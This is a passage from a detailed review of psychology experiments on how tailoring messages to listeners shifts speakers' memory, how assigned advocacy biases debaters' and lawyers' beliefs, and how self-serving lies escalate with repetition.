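| 2 (66 students) | Fellow student | Not told | +0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Trainee hairdresser | Not told | +0.75 | +0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 (127 students) | Fellow student | Yes | +1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3 | Fellow student | No | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | Yes | +0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
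| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | No | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

When students heard that Armin had failed, the slant in their recall almost disappeared, although their descriptions had been about as slanted as everyone else's. The description cannot simply have replaced the passages in memory, because the students could still produce a balanced version once they had a reason to. Dissonance does not explain this well either, because students should have felt more uncomfortable about having written a slanted message if it also failed.

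Students in the third experiment also rated how much they could trust Armin's judgement of other people, from 1 to 7. The group averages ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 after he succeeded and from 3.2 to 3.8 after he failed. Among students with relatively high trust, those who wrote more favourable descriptions also recalled the text more favourably (a correlation of 0.44). Among students with low trust, the two were unrelated (0.01).

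The result can also be explained without trust in Armin. A student who hears that Armin couldn't recognise Michael has good reason to suspect that her description was off, and may then stick more closely to the text. On either explanation, people can set a slanted message aside when something makes them doubt it. But each average in the table comes from only about 16 students, so there could still be a moderate slant even where the gap is near zero.

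The German research group FOR 2812 reports in *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory* that participants responded faster to traits that matched the listener's opinion than to traits that didn't. This difference was associated with a stronger feeling of sharing the listener's view. A trusted listener may therefore influence memory partly by making some details come to mind more easily.

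### Listeners whom the speaker trusts less

Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll chose trainee hairdressers as listeners because students in a pilot study felt they had little in common with them but still slanted descriptions to suit them. In the second experiment, the kind of listener made a clear difference to recall. In the third, the gap was 0.85 when the hairdresser explicitly succeeded, and the difference between the two kinds of listener was not statistically reliable. Having little in common with the listener seems to weaken the effect, but good evidence that he understood the message can partly make up for it.

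In later experiments, German students wrote for Turkish listeners. Echterhoff and colleagues report in their 2009 review that the students slanted their descriptions as much as they did for German listeners, and more often said they had made an effort to do so. But their memories of Michael did not shift to match what they had written. The reviewers think the students were being polite, or trying not to seem prejudiced, and did not take the listener's opinion as information about Michael.

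The listener's background matters less when he seems knowledgeable. *Adjusting shared reality* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2013) again found no slant in memory when the experimenter merely reported that an out-group listener had succeeded. But *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2017) found that the slant returned when German students wrote for three Turks who all agreed about the person.

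In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) tested the role of trust by having 57 students in Japan write an email describing a laptop to a group of six people who liked or disliked it. Students slanted their emails towards the group's opinion when the group seemed close-knit and they trusted its judgement. Slanting the email moved their own impression of the laptop towards the group's. The study extends the idea beyond descriptions of people, but 57 students is a small sample for testing how three factors combine. The students also rated their trust at the end, so some may have trusted the group because they had come to agree with it.

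### Slanting for money or on instruction

Debaters, lawyers and volunteers who lie at an experimenter's request all have an outside reason for what they say. The most relevant experiments are therefore those in which researchers varied people's reasons for slanting a message.

In one set of experiments, published in 2008, some students could earn money by matching the listener's opinion, and others tried to entertain him with a caricature. Echterhoff and colleagues report that both groups slanted their descriptions more than students who adjusted theirs without such an incentive. But only the students without an incentive later showed a slant in memory.

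Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, tested something closer to an instructed lie. They told about half of 156 students in Bielefeld to describe Michael favourably or unfavourably, whichever matched the listener's opinion. The others learned the listener's opinion but were not told to match it.

| | No instruction | Told to match the listener's opinion |
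|---|---|---|
| Slant in the description | Clear | Stronger |
| Slant in recall towards the listener's opinion (d) | 0.95 | None; 0.32 in the opposite direction, not significant |
| Correlation between tone of description and tone of recall | 0.45 | −0.01 |

With 79 students in the instructed group, these figures are hard to reconcile with a slant of more than about 0.1 standard deviations towards the listener's opinion. The instructed students who slanted their descriptions most did not recall the passages in the opposite tone. They should have done so if they had noticed their exaggeration and corrected for it by leaning the other way.

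Kopietz and colleagues also varied whether students learned the listener's opinion before or after reading about Michael, and this made no detectable difference. Students who adjusted their message without an instruction could form an impression of Michael first and still revise their memory of him later. Their memory had therefore not changed only because they read the passages with Armin's opinion in mind.

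These findings suggest that people keep track of why they said something. A student who called Michael stubborn because the experimenter told her to can attribute her words to the instruction, so she has no reason to treat them as evidence about him. That explanation isn't available to a student who used the word without meaning to while writing to someone who knows him.

An outside reason for adjusting a message tends to protect memory, but two results suggest that it may not always do so. Kopietz and colleagues asked students how much external motives had shaped their descriptions. The instructed students gave higher ratings, but students' ratings did not predict how slanted their memories were. In 2002, Alexander Todorov told some participants to match the listener's opinion. Their impressions of the person stayed unbiased, but their memories still shifted, as Echterhoff and colleagues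 acknowledge.

The tuition-fee essays do not necessarily contradict this, although students who were told to write them changed their opinions as much as students who had a choice. The students had to think of arguments, whereas calling Michael stubborn gives the writer no new information about him. The two kinds of experiment also measured different things, and a person could plausibly remember the facts correctly and still feel differently about them.

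### Two listeners who disagree

In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022), 151 students at Columbia University read about a man named James and then described him to one listener who liked him and another who disliked him. The text contained ambiguous, clearly favourable and clearly unfavourable passages.

The students slanted each description to suit its listener. First descriptions averaged +1.62 when meant for the listener who liked James and −0.41 when meant for the one who disliked him. Second descriptions averaged +1.74 and −0.97, respectively. About ten minutes later, the experimenter told each student that one listener had identified James and the other had not. The recalled text averaged +0.66 when the successful listener was the one who liked James and −0.01 when it was the one who disliked him, a difference of roughly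 0.4 standard deviations.

Every student had written both a favourable and an unfavourable description, so writing a slanted message cannot by itself explain the difference. Pinelli and colleagues think the students adopted the view of the listener they had connected with. But the researchers did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that the news may just have drawn attention to one listener and his opinion. The tone of the description written for the successful listener did not explain the slant in memory, although it had in earlier experiments with a single listener.

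A week later, 109 of the students recalled the text again, and their recall was no longer slanted. Higgins and Rholes had found a slant after two weeks, but their participants had written for only one listener and had not already recalled the text once. The effect can evidently last more than a day, but it is unclear how often it does, because many of the experiments tested memory after about ten minutes.

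### Typing a message or saying it in person

In the usual design, the participant never meets the listener. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, had 70 students in Tianjin describe one person by typing and another face to face. The listener was an experimenter posing as a participant. In the face-to-face version, the listener could show agreement or disagreement with expressions and gestures but could not speak. Afterwards, the students heard that the listener had identified the person.

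The students' recall followed the listener's opinion in both settings. Yin and Liu then measured how far the recalled text was from neutral, in either direction:

| Average distance from neutral (0–5) | Typing | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Listener liked the person | 1.76 | 3.17 |
| Listener disliked the person | 2.10 | 0.78 |

They conclude that typing increases the memory bias when the listener is negative, and that talking increases it when the listener is positive. A simpler interpretation also fits the numbers. Talking face to face may just have made students kinder about everybody, without changing how much the listener influenced them. If nearly all the recalled texts leaned towards the listener's opinion, the gap between students with positive listeners and those with negative ones was almost 4 points, whether they typed or talked.

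The 4-point gap is about twice the largest in Cologne. It is also wider than the gap between the students' own descriptions, which is odd if the descriptions produced it. The listener knew which opinion to display and may have reinforced it in person, but that would not explain why the gap was equally wide after typing. Answers to three questionnaires about closeness and shared reality did not explain the difference between the settings.

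### From slanted descriptions to lies

Researchers in Germany, the United States, Japan and China have all reported the effect, but many of the studies share authors. There appears to be no preregistered replication comparable with the 39-laboratory study of essays, and no meta-analysis of the whole literature. The closest substitute is from 2017, when Echterhoff and colleagues pooled their own experiments and found more memory bias when the listeners had more expertise, when they agreed with one another, and when the speaker had actually written a slanted message. Because this analysis covers only one team's experiments, it cannot show how many other attempts failed. The Cologne experiments were designed to detect an effect of 1.2 standard deviations, and their groups were nearly as small as those in the early essay experiments.

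The participants also slanted their descriptions without saying anything false. "Stubborn" was a fair word for Michael, and a student who used it may have half believed it already. A liar would have had to call him fickle after reading that he hardly ever changes his mind, and the lie would have conflicted much more clearly with what she remembered. The researchers did not test whether participants became more willing to deceive anyone. Some students may have remembered the passages correctly but kept to their own descriptions for consistency, since their payment or course credit did not depend on accurate recall.

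It probably also matters that nobody had an opinion of Michael beforehand. In a second experiment, Kopietz and colleagues gave 74 students made-up results from a test of how well they judged other people. Only those told they were poor judges slanted their descriptions towards the listener's opinion and later remembered Michael with the same slant. People who feel sure of their own judgement seem to rely less on other people's. FOR 2812 plans to test this by strengthening speakers' confidence in their first impression, and expects the memory bias to shrink. If so, a debater with firm views on tuition fees should be harder to sway than a student who has only just read about Michael.

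## Debaters and lawyers assigned to a side

Students told to match a listener's opinion slanted their descriptions of Michael but later recalled the facts about him without a slant. They could attribute what they had said to the instruction. Debaters and lawyers can do so just as easily, because everyone in the room knows that an organiser or a client gave them their side. If this protects private opinion, they should keep their earlier beliefs after a debate or a case. Psychologists call a shift in private judgement towards the assigned side "role-induced bias".

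American teachers of public speaking argued over assigned sides in the 1950s, though they worried more about honesty than about bias. College tournaments expected each team to argue for the year's motion in some rounds and against it in others. In the 1954–55 season the motion was that the United States should recognise the communist government of China, and some colleges refused to take part. In "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides" (1957), Richard Murphy argued that a public speech commits the speaker, so students should study a question until they know what they think and then defend only that. Nicholas Cripe and George Dell were among those who replied to defend the practice. Its defenders saw a tournament round as an exercise that nobody took for a statement of personal conviction. They seem to be right on the traditional definition of lying, since a debater does not intend the judges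 to think that she chose her side. But neither side had much evidence about how arguing an assigned case affects the debater's own opinion.

### Asking debaters what they believe

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online, hosted from Amsterdam and London. Most of the debaters were students, and on average they had more than two years of debating experience. They argued 19 motions in total, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union and breaking up technology companies.

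In each round, a random draw assigned two teams of two to each side. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, before an hour of debate. The draw was public, so debaters could not think they had been given their side because it was the better one. A volunteer in a laboratory might well think so, and reasonably change her mind.

Debaters filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, another in each round just before they spoke, and another straight after the debate. The surveys measured beliefs and attitudes, not honesty. Debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement that would help one side was true. For the motion regretting free movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated how likely it was that teams proposing the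 motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, which depends on the strength of the case and not on the debater's own skill. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured a side.

The researchers paid for accuracy on the two probability questions. A debater who reported a probability r won a prize with a chance of 1 − (1 − r)² if the statement was true and 1 − r² if it was false. If she really thought the probability was p, her overall chance of winning was

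1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

A debater's expected chance of winning is highest when she reports what she believes. If she is 70% confident and reports 70%, she expects to win 79% of the time, compared with 75% if she reports 90%.

The two sides gave the same answers to the factual questions before anyone knew the motions, but their answers differed after 15 minutes of preparation.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
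|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the motion (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Probability that the motion's supporters win elsewhere (points out of 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation to the charity on the motion's side (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Before the debate, the first two gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26 and 0.23), while the donation gap could easily have been due to chance. Even after the debate, the donation gap was very small. Fifteen minutes of preparing a case evidently changed what debaters thought was true more than what they were willing to support with someone else's money.

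The shift also varied widely between motions. It reached 0.83 standard deviations for factual beliefs about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but on a few motions it was near zero or slightly in the opposite direction. Motions that produced a large shift in factual beliefs did not reliably produce a large shift in confidence. An experiment that uses a single topic, as most of the essay experiments did, could therefore find an effect well above or below the typical one.

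Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with those of seven laboratory studies in which people negotiated, gave advice or made a case from an assigned position. The average effect in those studies was 0.87 standard deviations. The debaters' average across all three measures was 0.18, about a fifth as large. The weak donation result lowers that average, and on the two belief measures alone the debaters' effect was about 28% of the laboratory average. The researchers suspect that journals favoured larger laboratory effects and that experimenters chose cases on which opinions change easily. Both suspicions are plausible given the results when 39 laboratories repeated one of the essay experiments.

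### An hour of argument and ten times the money

Listening to the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters closer together. The gap on facts narrowed by about 2 points and the gap in confidence widened by about 1, and either change could be chance. The table exaggerates the growth in the confidence gap because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online events, where the gap beforehand had been 6.9 points. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller change in either direction.

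Debaters learned more of the other side's arguments, but their bias about the facts stayed roughly the same. At the online events, they could name an average of 2.8 opposing arguments before the debate and 3.5 after it, and their own side's share of all the arguments they listed fell from 57.0% to 54.5%.

At the online tournaments, the prize for an accurate answer was either €5 or €50. The factual gap was about 8 points with either prize. The confidence gap was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

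This is weaker evidence of a stubborn belief than it may seem. The penalty in the formula above grows with the square of the error, so a small error barely reduces the chance of winning. If each side drifted 3.5 points from what it would otherwise have said, its chance of winning fell by about 0.12 percentage points, worth 6 cents on a €50 prize. The researchers also paid out on only a couple of each debater's answers. Debaters did lose more than that in total. Their chance of winning was about 65%, compared with 69% for the adjudicators who answered the same questions, a difference that Schwardmann and colleagues value at €2 per large prize. Some of that difference may be because the adjudicators knew more. A debater could have given an answer she privately doubted, to stay in the spirit of her case, and hardly noticed the loss.

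Two facts are better evidence that the debaters answered sincerely. They answered different factual questions before and after each debate, so they had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Only 19% guessed anything like the study's purpose, and excluding them did not shrink the effect.

### Law students arguing a case

This matters in legal practice because a client deciding whether to settle needs a forecast of the outcome, and a lawyer who has talked herself into believing the client's case will give a poor one.

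*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students argued an insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one the defendant, and one played a judge. Most groups argued for ten minutes, and then everyone answered an anonymous survey about who would win.

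Half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The gap between the two sides' lawyers is 30 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 41). This gap is evidence of bias whatever the right answer is, because two groups formed without regard to their opinions should agree on average, so at least one of them must be wrong. The same gap could occur even if 70% of the students were unaffected.

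In most semesters, students had their roles for 40 minutes or less before making the prediction. In the first semester they had them for five days, and the gap was almost the same. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four American law schools after moot court competitions, in which students prepare and argue an appeal for an assigned side. The median student had spent over 30 hours on the case, and students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had represented. Assignment was effectively random at three of the four schools. So the bias can arise within an hour and still be present after weeks of work, though the two studies differ too much to show whether the extra time strengthens it.

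Spamann also tried to remove the bias. In the last two semesters, half the students read a message before the survey telling advocates that their role was over and that the teacher now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the message and 31 among in-class students who did not. But only 51 advocates saw it, and the interval around their gap runs from about zero to 52. The paper's title is more confident than this result supports, because a reminder might do nothing or might remove most of the bias.

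### Practising lawyers

Practising lawyers are too optimistic about their cases, but they choose their clients and may choose ones they already believe. To rule this out, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, randomly assigned whom each participant would represent. They ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants in total. Eight used online volunteers, and two used practising lawyers, with 200 in each.

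In the first experiment, volunteers read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement, and were told whether he had done it. They then learned they would defend or prosecute him in a game, with a $10 bonus for the best five players on each side. The game required no arguments. Players would see a photograph of Harrison with the word "guilty" or "innocent" under it and have to delete the word by pressing the space bar.

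Participants also read about good and bad things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change or stealing a bicycle, and rated how far each act reflected his true self. The table gives the average rating for his good acts minus the average for his bad acts, so a positive number means a kinder view of him. In the lawyers' version, a chemical company was suing Harrison, a former employee, for publishing its trade secrets in a book, and each lawyer imagined working for him or for the company.

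| Participants and case | On Harrison's side | Against Harrison |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who knew whether he was guilty | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Volunteers who did not know and had to guess correctly | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Volunteers told there was a 60% chance he was the man on a robbery video | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Lawyers | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Lawyers with a chance of $200 for a correct guess about the theft | +0.3 | −0.6 |

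In every row, people on Harrison's side had a higher opinion of him. Melnikoff and Strohminger report similar shifts in beliefs about guilt and punishment, and conclude that the bias is automatic and that advocates cannot switch it off.

The lawyer experiments show only that lawyers are not immune. There is no factual answer to which of a man's acts reflect his true self, and the $200 lottery rewarded only the guess about the theft, so lawyers lost nothing by rating their client generously. They were also answering an online survey about an imaginary engagement. *Reporting Summary* (Melnikoff, 2020) records that six of the ten experiments were preregistered and that the researchers dropped 593 respondents, about 16%, for failing checks that they understood their task.

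### Reading a case with a side in mind

The simplest explanation of the bias is that people look for arguments on one side, find them, and forget how one-sided the search was. During preparation, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% of the shift in confidence and 58% of the shift in donations. They assume that arguments lead to belief, but some of the imbalance may arise because debaters who are already persuaded of a case think of more arguments for it.

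A series of bargaining experiments gives firmer evidence because the researchers controlled when people learned their role. Participants read the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first experiment, which George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1993, with eighty undergraduates and eighty law students. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted a judge's award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did, and their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps were large compared with the judge's actual award of $30,560.

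In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues told some of their 94 participants their role before they read the case file and told the others afterwards. Opponents who knew their roles before reading disagreed considerably more, both about what the judge would award and about what was fair. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the order made a difference of 0.93 standard deviations for the award and 1.09 for the fair settlement. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, they found differences of 0.39 and 0.65, about half the original size but still larger than the average shifts at the debating tournaments.

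Both groups in that experiment wanted to win. If that wish alone produced the whole bias, people assigned a side after the reading should have been as biased as those assigned one before it. The bias seems to depend partly on taking in the evidence while already looking at it from one side. Lawyers are probably prone to it, because they nearly always hear about a case from the client who wants to hire them.

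In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) had 149 students in Bonn act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students read twelve pieces of evidence and had 20 minutes to sketch a speech to the court. During that time they could reopen any piece on a computer that recorded each time they opened one. They then predicted the verdict of a real panel of German judges, and earned an extra €5 if they were right. Of the prosecution's interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's.

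The computer records are evidence against selective search, at least of a simple kind. Interns on both sides opened the incriminating and the exonerating evidence about equally often, but they gave it different weight. Before they knew about the case, the interns had rated similar facts in harmless settings, such as how far to trust a witness who was 95% sure he had seen someone delivering flowers. At the end they rated the facts as they applied to the theft. On a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution's interns rated the exonerating evidence 125 points lower than before, and the defence's interns rated the incriminating evidence 55 points lower. Both groups hardly changed their ratings of the evidence for their own side.

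Engel and Glöckner think that people settle on the most coherent story and then, without noticing, discount whatever does not fit it. Their statistics are consistent with this account, but the students gave the second set of ratings after predicting the verdict, so some who predicted a conviction may then have lowered their ratings of evidence that cast doubt on it. The basic difference between prosecution and defence was also modest for a sample of that size, and was significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores any shift in the opposite direction.

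A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the prize to €100, paid to one in ten. This was a much stronger incentive than the debaters had, because a wrong prediction won nothing. Students took far longer over their predictions, but the gap between the sides was 16 points, no smaller than before, though with so few students it could more easily be due to chance. In both experiments, the faster half of the students showed the bias and the slower half showed no clear sign of it. Careful thought may correct the bias, or people with little bias may find the question harder and take longer to answer.

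If advocates misjudge a case because they neglect the other side's arguments, making them list the weaknesses of their own case should help. In 1998, Babcock and colleagues reported that it did for 98 business students. Without this exercise, students on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award over $20,000 higher than those on the driver's side did. When students listed weaknesses first, the gap fell below $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The instructions also told students how far apart the two sides usually were, so some may simply have adjusted their figures. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they thought too suggestive from the instructions and tried again with 468 students from twelve law schools. Listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but not in what students considered a fair settlement.

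### Wanting one's side to be right

The remaining bias about fairness suggests that students had a motive to favour their own side, as well as more arguments for it. A student can admit that the judge will probably award little and still feel that her client deserves more.

Melnikoff and Strohminger have the best evidence for a motive, because people in several of their experiments had no case to prepare. In one, some participants expected to defend Harrison, while others learned the rules of the defence lawyer's game knowing they would never play. Those who only learned the rules attributed 42% of his good acts and 70% of his bad acts to his true self, compared with 52% and 58% among those who expected to play. Knowing what a defence lawyer does was therefore not enough to make people see Harrison more kindly, and they had to expect to defend him themselves.

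In another experiment, participants were going to make an election poster either for or against a player called dm88. First, they saw how dm88 had marked his own quiz answers, sometimes honestly and sometimes not. They could add up to five cents to his pay for each honest report and deduct up to five for each dishonest one. Those who would campaign for him added 4.1 cents for honesty and deducted 3.0 for dishonesty, while those who would campaign against him added 3.6 and deducted 4.2. This suggests that a role can change how severely people punish someone else's dishonesty, but it doesn't show that a role changes their own honesty.

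However, the poster experiment mixes advocacy with self-interest. The campaigners would earn $5 if dm88 won and his opponents would earn $5 if he lost, so he was a teammate to one group and a rival to the other. People are kinder to teammates whether or not they have to speak for them, so the bias cannot be attributed to advocacy alone. A lawyer's position is similar, since she also gains when her client wins.

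The timing effect in the bargaining experiments is hard to explain by motive alone. A search for arguments doesn't easily explain the space-bar game either, unless people silently rehearse a defence as soon as they hear they will need one. Motive and the search for arguments probably work together, with the wish to win influencing which arguments people look for and how strictly they judge the rest.

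This may also be why an outside excuse protected the students who described Michael but not the advocates. Advocates, like the essay writers, have to find reasons, and a good reason is no weaker because someone else asked for it.

### Believing a case in order to argue it better

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception helps people persuade others. People who lie knowingly may give themselves away through nervousness or hesitation, while someone who has come to believe her own case has nothing to hide. On this theory the bias is a means of persuasion, whereas on the accounts above it is a side effect of preparing a case. The theory also implies that a person who has deceived herself can mislead others more effectively than a knowing liar, even though she is sincere and therefore not lying.

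The theory predicts that people will shift their beliefs when they expect to have to persuade someone. Schwardmann and van der Weele found this in a 2019 experiment with 688 participants. Those who knew they would have to convince others that they had scored high on an intelligence test rated their chance of having done well 6 percentage points higher than those who did not know (d = 0.31).

It also predicts that believers will argue better, but the evidence conflicts. At the debating tournaments, adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to speakers whose beliefs matched their assigned side. This held even for beliefs reported before the sides were drawn, so preparing well can't have produced them. But the link was only marginally significant. Eigen and Listokin found the opposite in moot courts, where more overconfident students did worse according to their legal writing instructors. Overlooking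 objections may make students both overconfident and worse at writing briefs, so this doesn't show that belief itself did any harm.

Neither setting is quite what von Hippel and Trivers had in mind, because debating judges and writing instructors know that the advocate did not choose her side and are not looking for signs of insincerity. Believing might help a salesman more if his customer wants to know whether he would buy the product himself. For advocates whose side is openly assigned, the evidence favours the side-effect explanation, mainly because the supposed benefit of believing it is so hard to find.

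### Whether training protects advocates

Law schools teach students to see both sides, and lawyers like to think that they can argue for a client without changing their own views. The results for debaters partly support this. Those with less than the median experience shifted their factual beliefs by 10.0 points, while those with more shifted by about 4. The shift was similarly smaller among debaters with a record of success at big tournaments. But experienced debaters were just as biased as the rest in their confidence that their side would win in other rooms.

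Experience may not cause even the first difference. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of debating, and people who are easily swayed by the side they argue may quit sooner. Experienced debaters may also know more about the topics, which would make them less likely to get facts wrong but wouldn't help them guess the results in other rooms.

Knowing about the bias does not seem to remove it. The online tournaments' adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted a gap of 10.5 points on facts, when the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was within a point of the actual gap, yet debaters from the same circles still showed the bias.

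Stark and Milyavsky found no difference in bias between first-, second- and third-year law students, or between those who had and had not taken a course on evidence. Students who strongly disliked ambiguity were more biased. In Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments, the lawyers' ratings of Harrison moved less than the volunteers' did. This might be a benefit of training, but the two groups judged different cases.

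Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California. The plaintiffs' side had turned down an offer better than the eventual verdict in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. The defendants' side made the equivalent mistake in 24%, at an average cost of $1.14 million. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference. These figures overstate how often lawyers misjudge, because cases in which both sides judged well mostly settle before trial. Clients also have a say in which offers to refuse. Still, if experience gave much protection against misjudgment, the more experienced lawyers should have done better.

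In the laboratory, listing the weaknesses of one's own case works better than general training, but this may not extend to legal practice. Another team tried to reduce overconfidence in practising lawyers working on real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. They suggested that overconfidence is harder to reduce in lawyers with a real stake in the outcome.

### How long the bias lasts and whether arguing many sides cancels it

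Most of these studies measured belief within minutes or hours. On the second day of the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated the factual questions that debaters had answered before the first round. The gap between the two sides was still 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, although the debaters had since argued at least one unrelated motion. It did not depend on the round they had just finished. The researchers could not contact the debaters after the tournament. Engel and Glöckner cite earlier work in which the re-weighting of evidence wore off after a while, so the next-day effect may not last.

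Debaters at these events argued four or five motions over a weekend and were randomly assigned a side for each. On average, this should not push anyone to the left or the right, because a socialist is as likely to argue for weaker unions as against them. But each shift concerns a different question, so the shifts do not cancel as opposite pushes on one belief would. A debater's politics can therefore stay the same while several of their beliefs about particular facts become slightly distorted.

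The debates may even have reduced political differences in what debaters believed. Before they spoke, debaters whose politics matched the motion rated the facts that supported it 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. The estimates are imprecise, and the questions differed before and after, so the fall could be partly chance. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because many debaters were arguing against their own leanings, and that the bias towards the assigned side persisted because the debate kept reinforcing it.

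None of these experiments had people argue for a motion and then against it, as American colleges required debaters to do in the 1950s. The closest evidence suggests that this may reduce bias. Students who listed the weaknesses in their own case made less biased predictions, and Greenwald's students judged arguments more evenly when they expected to write against their own view. If arguing the second side undoes part of the effect of arguing the first, Murphy's proposal that debaters defend only what they believe would remove a useful corrective. A prosecutor who spends twenty years on one side has no such corrective, and the small shifts in her views may all go in the same direction. No one has followed lawyers randomly assigned to prosecution or defence for long enough to find out.

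## Repeated lies told for personal gain

The studies of debaters and lawyers measured what advocates believed, not whether advocacy made them more willing to deceive. Other researchers have measured lying directly by giving people many chances to lie for money and checking for escalation, meaning larger or more frequent lies. *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), the best-known of these studies, reported that lies grew when the liar profited from them, and that a brain region linked to emotion responded less and less.

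### Advising a partner about a jar of pennies

Each volunteer at University College London acted as adviser to a partner, who posed as another volunteer but worked for the experimenters. On each trial, the adviser saw a large photograph of a glass jar full of pennies and typed advice on how many pounds it held. The partner supposedly saw a smaller picture for one second, read the advice and submitted an estimate for both of them. The experimenters privately told the adviser that every jar held between £15 and £35, and that the partner did not know this.

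They also told the adviser that the partner would always believe that accurate estimates paid best for both of them. In fact, the payment rule changed after every 60 trials. In a baseline block, both players earned more for accuracy. In the other three blocks, an overestimate benefited the adviser at the partner's expense, both players, or the partner at the adviser's expense. Nobody instructed the advisers to lie.

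Each of 30 jars appeared twice in every block. Accuracy paid best in the baseline block, so the adviser's average advice for a jar in that block served as her honest estimate of what it held. If she advised £22 and £24 for a jar, her honest estimate was £23. If she advised £30 for the same jar in another block, her dishonesty on that trial was £7. Because her advice is compared with her own estimate, misjudging a jar does not count as dishonesty.

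To test for escalation, Garrett and colleagues fitted a straight line to each adviser's answers in each block:

dishonesty = a + b × trial number.

A positive b means that the lies grew. The researchers standardised b so that people who told small lies counted as much as people who told large ones. They tested whether the average b differed from zero, allowing for how dishonest each person was at the start. In the table, the further the test statistic t is from zero, the stronger the evidence of a trend, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant. The analysis covered 55 of the 58 participants.

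| Who gained from an overestimate | Average dishonesty | Test for escalation | Correlation between trial number and the group's average lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser gained, partner lost | £7.11 | t = 3.38, p = 0.001 | 0.66 |
| Both gained | £12.84 | t = 2.25, p = 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Partner gained, adviser lost | −£0.16 | t = −0.27, p = 0.79 | −0.23 |

The correlations look large because averaging 55 people's answers removes most of the variation between them, so they do not show that each adviser's lies grew steadily. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary in the same journal, describes the increase as small but gradual.

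Advisers could not simply have been getting used to bigger rewards. The experimenters told them that the money at stake varied at random from trial to trial, gave no feedback, and said that one randomly chosen trial would determine the payment. About 45% of advisers guessed that the study was about dishonesty or trust, but they behaved much like the others, and none guessed that it was about escalation.

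### Lies that benefited only the partner

Advisers lied most when both players gained, so they evidently cared about the partner's earnings too. But the third block cannot show whether lies told for someone else escalate, because hardly anyone lied when doing so cost them money.

Garrett and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which a lie affected only one player's pay. They tested 35 people and excluded ten who said they had suspected the partner was not a real volunteer. The remaining 25 told lies that benefited only themselves in some blocks and only the partner in others. The lies for themselves grew (t = 4.53, p < 0.001). The advisers also lied for the partner, but those lies showed no reliable growth (t = 1.62, p = 0.12). The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.01), which matters because a trend can fail to reach significance just because the sample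 is small.

This contrast suggests that repetition alone does not wear down people's reluctance to lie, since the lies for the partner should then have grown as well. Tiredness or carelessness would also have affected both kinds of lie. Something about personal gain seems necessary for lies to grow, and debaters, actors and volunteers who lie at an experimenter's request mostly don't stand to gain. Extending the result to them goes beyond the data, though, because the advisers who lied for a partner chose to do so without being instructed.

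The growth in lying may also reflect early caution more than weakening morals. In the second experiment, advisers lied measurably for their partner from the start, while their lies for themselves started close to zero. The two starting levels were not reliably different, but some people may have hesitated to enrich themselves and relaxed once nothing bad happened. *The role of oxytocin on self‑serving lying* suggests that people in another experiment, whose lies seemed to increase over three rounds, may have become surer that nobody would catch them. People who are no longer afraid of being caught may still dislike lying as much as before.

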